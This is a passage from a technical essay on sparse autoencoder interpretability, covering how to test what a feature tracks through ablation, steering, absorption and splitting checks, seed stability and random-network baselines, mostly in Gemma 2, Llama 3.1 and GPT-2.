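Arad and colleagues measured the two roles separately, using the 20 tokens that best match a feature's decoder direction. The input score is the share of the feature's most activating tokens that are among those 20. The output score measures how probable the best-ranked of the 20 becomes when the feature is turned up on the neutral prompt "In my experience,". Among 100 random features from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, input scores were high and output scores near zero in the first half of the model. In the last third the pattern reversed, and few features scored high on both. An early feature labelled "code" may therefore mostly activate on code, while a late one with the same label may mostly make the model more likely to write it.

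### Reading a feature from the weights

Liu and Deng estimate both roles without running any text, by comparing the feature's encoder direction $e_i$ and decoder direction $d_i$ with the model's own matrices:

$$\ell^{\mathrm{in}}_i = W_E\, e_i, \qquad \ell^{\mathrm{out}}_i = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(d_i)$$

$W_E$ holds the model's vector for each input token, and $W_U$ holds the vectors it uses to score output tokens. The highest entries of $\ell^{\mathrm{in}}_i$ correspond to the tokens most likely to switch the feature on, and the highest entries of $\ell^{\mathrm{out}}_i$ correspond to the tokens the feature promotes.

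They also estimate how the feature affects attention in the next layer. Each attention head computes a query and a key for every token, and a token attends more to tokens whose keys better match its query. Multiplying $\mathrm{Norm}(d_i)$ by the head's query and key matrices shows how the feature changes the token's query and key. A feature that tracks grammar or continuity could help the model attend from a closing bracket to the opening one, or from a variable to the line that set it, without promoting any recognisable token.

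To test the predictions about attention, Liu and Deng ablated features that should concentrate a head's attention on a few targets. This changed the head's attention more than ablating a control feature did in 93% to 100% of pairs, depending on the model and layer. The same was true in 88% to 98% of pairs for features that should attract attention from later tokens. Averaged over all later tokens, the changes for this second group were small in absolute terms, with a median of about 0.001 or 0.002 in most layers.

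The method covers only the next layer's attention, and it can miss a role that the SAE has divided between features. If two features carry 60% and 40% of a direction, each gets only that share of the score, and both may fall below the threshold. In Gemma 2, $W_E$ and $W_U$ are the same matrix, so the tokens that an early feature seems to promote may just be those it responds to. In Llama 3.1 8B, which uses separate matrices, the tokens that features responded to differed from those they promoted. Early features matched coherent groups of input tokens, and late features matched coherent groups of output tokens.

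### Output-centric descriptions

Gur-Arieh and colleagues generated written descriptions of features from their effects on the model's output. One of their methods gives a language model the tokens that the feature's decoder direction promotes and suppresses most. The other turns the feature up on 32 short random texts and lists the tokens whose scores change most. To test a description, they steered the model with the described feature and with each of two random features, then asked another language model which of the three sets of texts fitted the description, a test that guessing would pass a third of the time.

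For SAE features in Gemma 2's residual stream, descriptions based on activating examples succeeded in 49.2% of cases, compared with 56.5% and 54.9% for the two output-based methods. The example-based descriptions were better at predicting which inputs activate a feature. Combining the sources improved both results.

They also compared the input and output descriptions of 100 features by hand. The two descriptions were similar for 41% of the features. For 23% they covered different aspects that made sense together, and for another 23% the output description was a more general version of the input one. For the remaining 13% they had no clear connection. These figures may overstate the agreement, because the comparison included only descriptions that had passed both the input and the output test.

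Output descriptions probably work better for cue-token features than for grammaticality or continuity features. A colon feature has an obvious list of output tokens, but a subject-verb agreement feature promotes "disgust" in one sentence and "disgusts" in another, so no fixed list describes it.

### Ablating a feature

The procedure for one feature is short.

1. Run the model up to the SAE's layer, and encode and decode the activation vector $x$.
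2. Keep the reconstruction error, $\varepsilon = x - \hat{x}$.
3. Set the feature to zero, decode again, add $\varepsilon$ back, and let the model finish the run.
4. Compare the output probabilities with those from an unmodified run.
5. Repeat all of this with control features.

The result of the third step is

$$x' = x - f_i\,d_i$$

so only the feature's own contribution disappears. Without $\varepsilon$, the comparison would also include the effect of everything the SAE fails to reconstruct, which could easily be larger than the effect of one feature.

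Ablating a feature may remove only part of the property it tracks. In the toy SAE at the start, the keyword feature once had a value of 1.4 when the keyword's true strength was 2, so ablating it would leave the keyword direction in the vector at strength 0.6. A small effect from ablation is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use the property.

The features ablated as a control should be active on the same text, and ablating them should remove a vector of about the same length. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) uses this kind of control on tasks that a model has to infer from examples in its prompt. Ablating nine selected features at the last token of the prompt lowered accuracy on one task from 100% to 18.4%. Ablating nine other features with a similar firing frequency and average strength left accuracy at 93.6% on average.

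Liu and Deng read each feature's output tokens from the weights, then checked them by ablation. At each of eight layers in Gemma 2 9B and eight in Llama 3.1 8B, they took 100 features tied to a clear cluster of tokens and ablated each one on the text that activated it most. The score (logit) of the feature's top token changed by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the controls. If the other scores stay the same, a change of 0.8 multiplies or divides the token's odds by 2.2, and a change of 7.1 by about 1,200.

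The contrast between selected and control features is probably somewhat exaggerated. Each control was active at the same token as the selected feature and had a decoder direction of nearly the same length, but Liu and Deng do not report matching the activations. The selected feature was at its peak there, while the control only had to be above zero, so ablating the control may have removed a much shorter vector. Liu and Deng also measured both effects on the token that the selected feature promotes most. The selected features still had far larger effects over the whole vocabulary, which answers the objection about the choice of token but not the one about unmatched activations.

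*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) shows that setting a component to zero can push it outside its normal range. This matters less for SAE features, which are zero on most tokens, but a code feature may never be zero in the middle of a program. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* instead replaces a feature's value with random draws from its own distribution, either at every token or only where the feature is active. The second version preserves where the feature is active but randomizes how strongly. If zeroing a code feature has a large effect and randomizing only its strength has almost none, the model probably uses whether the feature is active but not how strongly.

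### When the rest of the model compensates

An ablation can also have little effect because later parts of the model compensate for it. The best-documented case is in GPT-2 small, where a few attention heads copy the right name to the output when the model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that removing these heads raised the contribution of known backup heads from 0.57 to 1.68. The right name's lead over the wrong one fell by only 11%, from 2.57 to 2.29, so someone looking only at the output would think the original heads hardly mattered.

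Normalisation can produce a similar effect. If a layer scales the vector (3, 4) to length 1, it gets (0.6, 0.8). Removing the first entry leaves (0, 4), which becomes (0, 1), so the second entry has grown from 0.8 to 1 without any backup. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* adds that some apparent repair occurs because a later component normally counteracts the removed one. After the removal, it has less to counteract, so its effect weakens and the output changes less than expected.

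Later layers can compensate for an ablated feature, but the other features of the same SAE can't, because the encoder has already computed their values. One check is to hold the outputs of the later layers at their values from the unmodified run and ablate the feature again. A much larger effect than before suggests that those layers were compensating. The check also blocks the feature's useful effects through those layers, so it measures only the feature's direct effect.

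### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Expected effect of ablation | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Code tokens of many kinds become less probable in programs, with little change in prose | A role in something common to most programs, such as indentation |
| Grammaticality | The margin between good and bad versions shrinks in both prose and code | General damage that flattens all the model's preferences |
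| Continuity | Loss rises most on tokens that depend on earlier lines | A role in copying earlier names |
| Cue tokens | Only a few output tokens move, whatever the text | Texts in which only a few tokens were likely anyway |

Loss here is the average surprisal of the tokens that actually occur. The margin is $\log P(\text{good}) - \log P(\text{bad})$. Suppose that after `return sum(prices` the model gives `)` a probability of 0.6 and `]` a probability of 0.003, for a margin of 5.3. If ablation changes these to 0.4 and 0.02, the margin falls to 3.0. Ablation can only have this effect if the feature is active before the closing bracket, and this timing may also have affected Hardy and Padó's test. To rule out general damage, we can check that preferences unrelated to grammar, such as "Paris" over "Rome" after "The capital of France is", keep their margins.

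A test for continuity can use the last line of the earlier function, `return total / len(values)`, where `total` and `values` depend on earlier lines and `return` and `len` mostly don't. It should compare tokens of each kind that had a similar loss before ablation. It should also include names that a comment merely repeats, since a copying feature would affect those too.

The invented results below are for one candidate and a control.

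| Change after ablation | Candidate | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on all code tokens | +0.30 | +0.02 |
| Loss on prose | +0.03 | +0.02 |
| Margin for the correct bracket | −0.10 | −0.08 |
| Margin for the correct English verb | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| Loss on code tokens that depend on earlier lines | +0.31 | +0.02 |
| Loss on brackets and colons | +0.34 | +0.02 |

A rise of 0.30 makes the typical code token about 26% less probable. The rise is nearly the same for every kind of code token, and the margins move barely more than with the control, so these results favour the code explanation. The average rise alone would not be enough to support this conclusion. If brackets and colons made up a fifth of the tokens, a rise of 1.4 on them and 0.02 on the rest would also average about 0.30, but the cue-token explanation would fit better.

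### Choosing a steering strength

Steering adds the feature's decoder direction to the activations, usually at every token:

$$x' = x + s\,a\,d_i$$

where $s$ is the strength and $a$ sets the scale. The scale differs between studies. Galichin and colleagues used the feature's own maximum activation, Arad and colleagues use the largest activation of any feature on the prompt, and Ronge and colleagues multiply the direction by the strength alone. A strength of 5 in one paper may therefore be a much larger push than a strength of 5 in another.

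The explanations predict different outputs when a feature is turned up. Turning up a code feature on a prose prompt should make the model switch to code and write more than one kind of statement. A feature that favours well-formed text should reduce errors in both code and prose without changing the subject, and a continuity feature should make the model use earlier lines more consistently. A cue-token feature should mostly add the same few tokens.

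Turning a feature up has no effect if the strength is too low and makes the text incoherent if it is too high. Arad and colleagues count how many of the feature's 20 tokens appear in the output, divide by perplexity (the exponential of the average surprisal), and choose the strength with the highest ratio. If strengths of 2, 5 and 10 gave 0.2, 1.5 and 2.8 such tokens per text at perplexities of 10, 15 and 60, the ratios would be 0.02, 0.10 and 0.05, so they would choose 5. They also exclude strengths that give more than three of these tokens per text, which is useful because repetitive text is easy to predict and can have a low perplexity.

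Gur-Arieh and colleagues adjust the steering strength for each feature until the next-token probabilities differ from the unsteered model's by a fixed amount. A random feature adjusted to the same target changes the probabilities equally, so any remaining difference between the two outputs comes from the steering direction and not the size of its effect.

### Damage that looks like an effect

Arad and colleagues steer Gemma 2 2B with a layer 8 feature that fires on the word "primary" and has an output score near zero. At a moderate strength it has no clear effect on the text. At a high strength the model writes "school" again and again, with an occasional "education" or "primary", as though the previous word were always "primary". A count of education-related words would wrongly score this as a success. A hair feature in layer 22, by contrast, produces a coherent sentence about a girl's messy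 hair at its best strength, and the model repeats "hair" only at higher strengths.

Turning a feature up strongly could fill a page with brackets and indentation, which looks like code but may only mean that the model has broken down. A parser can check whether the output is valid Python, and turning up random features to a matched strength shows how much of the disorder would occur with any feature. The model's answers to unrelated questions are also worth checking.

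Selecting features by output score improves steering, but by less than the two- to threefold gain that Arad and colleagues report on AxBench, a benchmark that scores steered text for the intended concept, fluency and following instructions. They calculated that gain against the benchmark's published scores for SAEs, but their own run without the selection had already scored higher than those. Compared with that run, the best selection raised the score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07 in the published results.

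### Steering that depends on layer, strength and context

Ronge and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B with features from all its layers. Features in the middle layers worked best, while early ones tended to make the output chaotic and late ones had little influence. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) also finds that steering takes more strength in deeper layers. In a 9-billion-parameter model, 2.7% of the features tested at layer 20 and 46% of those at layer 36 did not respond at any strength tested, even though features that barely changed the output had already been excluded.

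This seems to conflict with the high output scores that Arad and colleagues found in late layers. Part of the reason may be that they scaled their push to the activations in each layer, whereas a fixed push becomes relatively weaker if activations grow with depth. They also scored a feature by its effect on its own tokens, which late features influence most directly.

Small changes in a feature's strength can change the result completely. Given the prompt "My favorite sport is", Llama named baseball. When Ronge and colleagues turned up a tennis feature, the model named soccer at strength 1 and tennis only at strength 2. A feature for coffee's effects on health produced coffee at strength 5, tea at 6 and faulty syntax at 8. They present these as examples and do not estimate how common such failures are. They also kept the random seed fixed and show one continuation per setting, so the switch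 to soccer may be a chance effect of disturbing the model. Taking many samples at each strength, and comparing them with samples from random features, would show whether it is.

Side effects also vary. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) measures whether a feature pushes the output in the same direction in different contexts, and how much it changes other features. Simple statistics of the feature partly predict both, but the useful statistics differ between models and SAEs. A steering strength that causes few side effects for one code feature therefore needs to be checked again for another.

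Turning a feature down can also be informative. In another example from Ronge and colleagues, a feature in layer 29 had the automatic label "references to coffee" but also fired on "coffin". They gave the model an unfinished sentence about five people at a funeral who "lowered the", which it normally continued with "coffin". With the feature at −20, the model kept the meaning but used related words such as "casket" instead, as the cue-token explanation predicts. A supposed loop feature could be tested similarly by turning it down and asking for a program that repeats a step. If the model avoids `for` but writes a working `while` loop, the feature probably tracks the keyword rather than the loop.

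## When a single feature is the wrong unit to explain

The tests so far examine what a given feature tracks. But SAE training determines which features exist, and a different dictionary size or random seed can produce different ones. Some gaps in a feature's activity also come from the SAE rather than the language model. Even a well-designed test of one feature can therefore lead to a wrong conclusion about the model.

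### Absorption in the "starts with S" feature

The best-documented case of absorption concerns spelling. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) asked Gemma 2 2B for the first letters of words and trained a linear probe for each letter on the activations at the word itself. In an SAE for layer 3, feature 6510 seemed to detect words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. But it did not activate on "short", although the probe classified that word correctly and the model could spell it.

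Another feature, 1085, fires on "short" in its various forms. The cosine similarity between its decoder direction and the S probe is only 0.12, about a fifth of feature 6510's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction to the activations. Ablating it at "short" reduced the model's preference for S far more than ablating any other feature did. After Chanin and colleagues removed the S direction from feature 1085, ablating what remained had no significant effect. The model therefore uses the fact that "short" begins with S, but this SAE stores that fact in the feature for "short".

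This arrangement lowers the sparsity penalty. Suppose the activation vector at "short" is the sum of two perpendicular unit vectors, one for S and one for "short". Two separate features would each have a value of 1, for an L1 penalty of 2λ. A single feature pointing halfway between them would have a value of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ, and would reconstruct the vector just as well. The penalty can be lowered in the same way whenever one property implies another. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, and more of it in SAEs with larger dictionaries or fewer active features.

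When a general feature fails to fire on a token it should cover, absorption is not necessarily the cause. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) counts a missed token as absorbed only if another feature fires in place of the general one. Across SAEs, the correlation between the miss rate and the absorption rate was just 0.15. Each absorbing feature accounted for only about 1% of the tokens that the general feature missed, so there may be many absorbing features to find.

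### A code feature that is silent on import lines

As an invented parallel, suppose that feature C has a value of about 7 on most lines of Python, but 0 on prose and on import lines like `import numpy as np`. The zeros on import lines count against the explanation that C tracks code. They even seem to support the explanation that it tracks logical continuity, because import lines usually come at the top of a file, where there is no earlier step to follow from.

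Before accepting either conclusion, we should look for other features that fire on import lines. Suppose feature M fires on them with an activation of 20. We train a linear probe to separate code from prose, which gives a direction θ of length 1. As with the grammaticality probe, a feature with decoder direction *d* adds its activation times θ · *d* to the probe's score.

| | Activation | θ · *d* | Contribution |
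|---|---|---|---|
| C on an ordinary line | 7 | 0.60 | 4.2 |
| M on an import line | 20 | 0.20 | 4.0 |

The contributions are nearly equal, so M probably carries the code signal on import lines. The probe's training texts should contain no import lines. Otherwise the probe could learn M's direction simply because every import line is code.

Finally, we ablate M on an import line and measure how much the probability that the next line is code falls relative to the probability that it is prose. We then repeat the ablation after removing θ from M's decoder direction. If only the first ablation has a large effect, M has absorbed the code signal, and the gap in C is not evidence against the code explanation. If M contributes almost nothing along θ and the probe's score is also low on import lines, the gap more likely comes from the language model itself.

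### How often features miss similar texts

Absorption is one cause of low sensitivity (recall). *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) measures sensitivity without a written description of the feature. Tian, Tian and Hu collected 15 short texts that activated the feature and asked GPT-4.1-mini to write ten similar ones. The sensitivity score is the share of the new texts that activate the feature.

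The method was applied to an SAE with about a million features on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Of the 1,347 features whose automated descriptions scored at least 0.9, 82 activated on half or fewer of the ten new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Chance explains little of this, because if every feature had a true activation rate of 0.9 and the texts were independent, only about two of the 1,347 would activate on half or fewer.

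Poor imitations don't explain the misses either. Annotators who did not know where each text came from rated 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, and they gave the same rating to 83% of further real examples.

Tian and colleagues found that average sensitivity fell from 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 features to 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million, so the rate of misses roughly doubled. These averages cover only features that were fairly common and still fired when the text was cut to ten tokens on either side of the activating token. In the largest SAEs, 79% of the features did not meet these conditions. A continuity feature that depends on a line much earlier in a program would probably be among them.

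The code examples that a candidate code feature misses are more useful than its score. If nearly all of them contain `import`, absorption is a likely cause. If they have nothing obvious in common, the feature may track something narrower than the examples it fires on suggest.

### Splitting and dictionary size

Splitting divides a feature into parts that are usually easy to name, unlike absorption, which leaves irregular gaps. In one SAE, Chanin and colleagues found one feature for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens starting with a capital "L". *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives an example closer to code, a punctuation feature that splits into features for commas, full stops and question marks. No general punctuation feature remains, and the splitting often continues as the dictionary grows.

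The choice between explanations can therefore depend on the size of the SAE. Suppose two SAEs are trained on the same language model. The smaller one has a single feature that fires on grammatical errors in both Python and English, while the larger one has a separate feature for each language. A researcher studying the smaller SAE's feature would find support for the grammaticality explanation, while one studying the larger SAE's Python feature would conclude that it tracks only Python syntax errors. Both would have described their features correctly.

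A *k*-sparse probe, a linear probe limited to *k* features, helps detect splitting. Suppose half the programs in a test are in Python and half are in SQL. A feature that fires on all the Python programs and nothing else has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, so its F1 score is 0.67. Adding a feature that fires on all the SQL programs raises the score to 1. Chanin and colleagues treat a rise of more than 0.03 as a sign of splitting.

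We can also compare SAEs of different sizes on the same layer by looking for the features in the smaller SAE whose decoder directions are most similar to the candidate feature's. This requires no training for Gemma 2 2B, because the original Gemma Scope includes residual-stream SAEs for that model with about 16,000 and 65,000 features.

### Training again with another seed

Two SAEs can also learn different features when their size, training data and language model are the same. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the random seed that sets an SAE's starting weights. They matched the features of two SAEs one to one and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both the encoder directions and the decoder directions. In SAEs with 131,000 features on a feed-forward sublayer of Llama 3 8B,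 two seeds shared only 30% of their features. Smaller SAEs on Pythia 160M shared 42%, and with nine seeds about 35% of the features still occurred in only one SAE.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on layer 7 of GPT-2. They call a feature stable if it has a match in at least 95% of the other SAEs and unstable if it has one in at most 5%. They matched features by decoder direction alone, a less strict rule than Paulo and Belrose's. The table shows how the result varied by SAE type.

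| SAE type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

Removing unstable features harmed the language model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features to allow for their firing less often. Unstable features also tended to respond to surface form. The word "substring" occurred in 38.9% of their automated descriptions and 11.3% of those for stable features. A candidate that does not reappear is therefore more likely to be a cue-token feature, although many stable features respond to single words too.

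An unstable feature can still belong to a stable group. Suppose one SAE has three features with the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another has (⅔, ⅔, −⅓), (−⅓, ⅔, ⅔) and (⅔, −⅓, ⅔). No direction in the first set has a cosine similarity above 0.67 with any in the second, so none of the features would count as a match. But both sets span the same three-dimensional space. Gerasimov and colleagues similarly found that the space spanned by unstable features in GPT-2 was largely the same from seed to seed. They do not claim this explains every unstable feature.

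Few public SAEs allow a check across seeds. Paulo and Belrose learned from the developers of the original Gemma Scope that all its SAEs started from the same seed, so a close match between layers could partly reflect that shared seed. Training a few new SAEs is often feasible. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained each of theirs in about 12 hours on a single graphics processor. With four new seeds, a feature with a 50% chance of reappearing each time would reappear in all four about 6% of the time.

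### Readable features in random networks

A feature with a clear description can still have these problems. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of the same models with random weights. As a control, they kept the trained weights but replaced each token's input vector with new random noise every time the token occurred.

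A language model wrote descriptions of 100 features from each SAE, then used each description to judge which texts had the right tokens marked. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while those for the control were near chance. The trained version had a clearer advantage in the smallest models.

A random network has not learned any grammar or programming, but it gives each token the same input vector every time the token occurs. An SAE can therefore find a feature for `return` or for an opening bracket, and a language model can describe that feature accurately. In the control, a token has no consistent vector, so an SAE cannot find such features. Heap and colleagues also found that features from the random networks mostly fired on one token or a few. Features from the trained models covered more varied tokens in later layers, but those from the random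 networks did not.

A single-token feature easily gets a high description score, so a feature described as "brackets in code" could come from a network that has learned nothing about code. Stability across seeds is a better guide to whether the network has learned anything. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, few features were stable, but description scores could still be high.

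Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and made part of the SAE random instead. In one version they fixed the decoder directions at random values, in another the encoder directions, and in a third they kept each decoder direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for editing the model's behaviour, while fully trained SAEs scored 0.90 and 0.72. The third version is only partly random, since a unit-length direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a learned component of length 0.6.

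Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on artificial data made from 3,200 known directions, some far more common than others. The SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but three of the four types recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, nearly all of them common. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 43%. A property that seldom occurs in the training text, such as a particular syntax error, may therefore have no SAE feature of its own even if the language model represents it.

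### Choosing between a feature, a group and a probe

Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that ablating one part of a split feature can understate the role of the whole, while ablating an absorbing feature can affect several properties at once. In both cases it makes more sense to test a group of features. The sum of their contributions to a probe's score at each token can replace the single feature's value in the eight-cell design or the cue tests. We should choose the group on separate texts and report its size, because a large enough group can reproduce almost anything a linear probe can detect. Comparing the group with random groups of the same size shows how much of the result comes from size alone.

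The random-network baseline should repeat the whole search. This means randomising the language model's weights, training an SAE on the randomised model, selecting the best feature in the same way as the original candidate, and running the same test texts through both models. Comparing the candidate with an average feature from the random network would be too easy a test, since the candidate is the best of thousands. Which unit to explain depends on the result.

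| Result | What to explain |
|---|---|
| The feature recurs across seeds and sizes, and the random network has nothing similar | The single feature |
| The feature does not recur, but a small group gives the same result in each SAE | The group |
| Only a linear probe on the full activations separates the texts | The probe's direction, with no claim about features |
| The random network has a feature that does equally well | Token identity, unless further tests rule it out |

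Repeating the search in neighbouring layers adds a weaker check. In GPT-2, most features with a match in the next layer were stable. A feature that appears in only one layer isn't necessarily an artefact, though, because the model may compute the property there and use it straight away.

### The case for and against using SAEs

Lamsiyah and colleagues advise researchers who want to predict a known property to start with a well-tuned linear probe rather than an SAE. For controlling the output, they suggest trying directions taken straight from the activations. One result they cite comes from CLaS-Bench, a test of whether steering can make Llama 3.1 8B answer in a chosen language. A direction computed from the full activations scored 84.5, compared with 42.3 for one computed from SAE features. The SAE may not be responsible for the whole gap, because the two methods used different layers and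 SAEs were available for only some layers.

The evidence on classification is mixed. Gallifant and colleagues (2025) reported that classifiers built on SAE features did better than those built on the full activations at the last token. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) found that a similar advantage shrank when the classifier without an SAE could also use the other tokens. Lamsiyah and colleagues don't think this settles the disagreement, because the studies also differed in their models, data and methods of choosing features.

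Another objection is that even a successful intervention may not show how the model works. In a small example from Lamsiyah and colleagues, the activations are (2, 0, 1) for input A and (0, 0, 0) for input B, and the output is the sum of the second and third numbers. The outputs therefore differ only because of the third number. Suppose an SAE feature has the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. Copying its value from A to B changes B's activations to (1, 1, 0) and its output from 0 to 1, the same as for A. But the feature doesn't explain why the original outputs differ. Its value differs between A and B because of the first number, which doesn't affect the output, and copying it changes the output through the second number, which is normally zero. Copying either of these numbers separately from A to B leaves the output at 0, which shows that neither accounts for the difference.

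SAEs have the advantage that training one requires no labels, and the same features can serve many different questions. Lamsiyah and colleagues consider an SAE most worthwhile when these reusable features help researchers discover something or compare results across questions, or when it has a demonstrated advantage in specificity or efficiency. They also cite work on subject-verb agreement in which controlled interventions on circuits of SAE features gave evidence that the model uses them, at least on the sentences tested.

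A probe is the natural starting point for finding out whether a model represents grammaticality at all, because grammaticality is a known property. An SAE is more useful when nobody has yet defined the category. For example, a probe trained on syntax errors might never have led anyone to the code-error feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, which responds to both a misspelt variable name and a division by zero. Once researchers have identified the category from the feature, they can label new examples and test the category with a probe as well.
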